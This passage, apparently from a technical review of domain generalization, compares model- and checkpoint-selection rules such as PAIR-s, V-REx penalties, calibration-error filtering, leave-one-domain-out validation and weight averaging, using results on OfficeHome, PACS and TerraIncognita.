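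On TerraIncognita, it lowered IRM's accuracy at three of the four camera sites by 3.1 to 8.0 points. Accuracy rose at the fourth site, which had been the worst, so the worst-domain figure improved. The new average has a large uncertainty of 3.8 points. For GroupDRO and domain-adversarial training, the change in average accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +1.2 points across the three datasets, but Chen and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose between runs for these two methods.

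The PACS results in the paper's main text come from a different test, which used labelled validation data from the hidden domain, so they don't show how well PAIR-s works when that domain is unseen.

Another weakness is that the losses and penalties come from a single batch of training data at each logged step, so they are noisy and can be low because of memorization. In the original two-bit problem, estimating the squared slope from 64 examples by multiplying the slopes from two halves of the batch gives a standard deviation of about 0.006 for the invariant predictor, while ERM's true squared slope is only 0.0018. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the noise and suggest evaluating for longer to reduce it.

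### A test on V-REx checkpoints

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested two rules modelled on PAIR-s, which they call "iid-last10" and "val-filter" but don't define. The first name matches Chen and colleagues' practice of considering only the last ten logged checkpoints, and the second seems to refer to an added filter on source validation accuracy. Liu and colleagues used 36 training runs per dataset, all with V-REx, because the required penalty wasn't available for their other training methods. The table gives mean accuracy on the hidden domains.

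| Dataset | Source validation | Last ten checkpoints | With accuracy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 57.4% | 50.0% | 57.4% |
| PACS | 79.8% | 70.1% | 80.0% |
| TerraIncognita | 41.7% | 40.0% | 41.4% |

The first rule lost 7.4 points on OfficeHome and 9.7 on PACS. With the accuracy filter, the penalty-based rule came within 0.4 points of source validation on all three datasets, but did slightly better than source validation only on PACS.

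If the first rule considered only the last ten checkpoints, untrained networks can't explain the lost accuracy. A more likely cause is the V-REx penalty, which takes full effect only after a certain number of steps and could have a weight as high as 100,000 in these runs. Such a strong penalty can equalize losses across domains by making the model worse in all of them. Source validation can then select an earlier checkpoint, but a rule limited to the last ten may not be able to. Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the final checkpoint or of a random choice from the last ten, so the harm could come from the restriction, the penalty or both.

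They note that their test does not reproduce PAIR-s in its original training setup. They also chose one checkpoint within each run, whereas Chen and colleagues' accuracy filter compares different runs. The test therefore provides little evidence about using the penalty to choose hyperparameters.

### What accuracy filtering leaves to the score

In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, a related score, calibration error, did badly without a filter. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It is closely related to invariance because, with two classes, a model whose predicted probabilities are correct at every confidence level in every training domain meets the full condition that the IRM penalty checks only on average.

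On OfficeHome, selecting the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error picked the untrained checkpoint in 94.4% of runs with one version of the measure and 95.6% with another. Mean accuracies on the hidden domains were 2.6% and 1.9%. An untrained classifier gives each of the dataset's 65 classes a probability of about 1.5% and is right about 1.5% of the time, so it is almost perfectly calibrated. On the other two datasets, the two versions picked the untrained checkpoint in 6% to 8% and 29% to 41% of runs.

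Liu and colleagues' own rule keeps only checkpoints whose source validation accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best in the run. They credit Wald and colleagues with proposing such a filter for calibration error in 2021. Liu and colleagues then rescale the validation loss and a calibration error computed for each class to run from 0 to 1 among the remaining checkpoints, and pick the checkpoint whose larger rescaled value is smallest.

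The rule was developed on PACS and then tested on 360 runs on the other two datasets. In those runs, accuracy on the hidden domains was 0.21 points higher than with source validation (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50), and loss and calibration error were lower. Across all 540 runs, including those on PACS, accuracy fell in 118, and in 76 of those it fell by at least one point.

The filter is so strict that the score has little influence on accuracy. On average, only 3.9 of 51 checkpoints passed, and in 149 of the 540 runs only one did. On PACS, choosing at random from the checkpoints that passed gave 80.4% accuracy, while source validation gave 80.7% and the full rule 80.6%. A rule with a strict accuracy filter will usually do about as well as source validation, whatever score it uses. The PAIR-style rule's recovery with filtering therefore shows that filtering prevents large losses, but it isn't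 evidence that the penalty is useful for selecting checkpoints.

A good score could still help choose among these checkpoints, because their source accuracy barely predicts their hidden-domain accuracy. In runs where at least three checkpoints passed, the average Spearman correlation between the two was −0.05 on OfficeHome, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on TerraIncognita.

The filter's width is hard to choose because the training domains don't show how much accuracy to give up. On Colored MNIST, the best shape model is about 10 points less accurate on the training domains than a color model, so a 0.5-point filter would remove the model that an invariance score should select. A filter wide enough to keep it will also admit many worse models on datasets where invariance doesn't reduce accuracy.

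Adjusting the chosen model's confidence may be enough if the aim is better probabilities. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues used source data to fit one softmax temperature to each selected model. The models chosen by source validation and by their own rule then had almost the same calibration error on the hidden domains (5.00 and 4.99 on their scale), and those chosen by source validation had a slightly lower loss.

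### Leaving out a domain or averaging checkpoints

Leave-one-domain-out selection is an alternative that measures accuracy on an unfamiliar domain directly but takes more compute. Liu and colleagues tested it with ERM and V-REx on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, which have four domains each. For each pair of domains, they trained a model on the other two and tested it on both members of the pair. When one member was the real hidden domain, they used only the accuracy on the other to choose a checkpoint. Using each model for both members halved the number of extra training runs, but the method still needed 216 on top of the 144 runs that produced the candidates.

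With hyperparameters fixed, the checkpoints it chose were 0.03 to 0.59 points less accurate than those chosen by source validation in all four combinations of algorithm and dataset, but their calibration error was 1.3 to 3.8 points lower. Adding the 0.5-point filter and the reliability ranking, both computed on the left-out domains, lowered calibration error by another 0.56 points but did not clearly change accuracy.

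Leaving out a domain looked more useful when it was also used to choose among three hyperparameter settings. Accuracy was then 0.5 points higher than with Liu and colleagues' source-only rule, but the interval ran from −0.5 to +1.2, with only three repetitions for each combination of algorithm and dataset. The models trained with a domain left out use two domains instead of three, so the best setting for them may not be the best for the final model.

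Liu and colleagues improved most on source validation by averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one. On a separate set of 180 OfficeHome runs, they averaged the weights of checkpoints from the part of training where validation loss was low. The averaged models were 62.6% accurate on the hidden domains, compared with 60.9% for models chosen by source validation and 61.0% for those chosen by their own selection rule. The method needs no extra training runs, but they had to recompute the networks' normalization statistics on training data after averaging. Without that step, accuracy was 48.4%.
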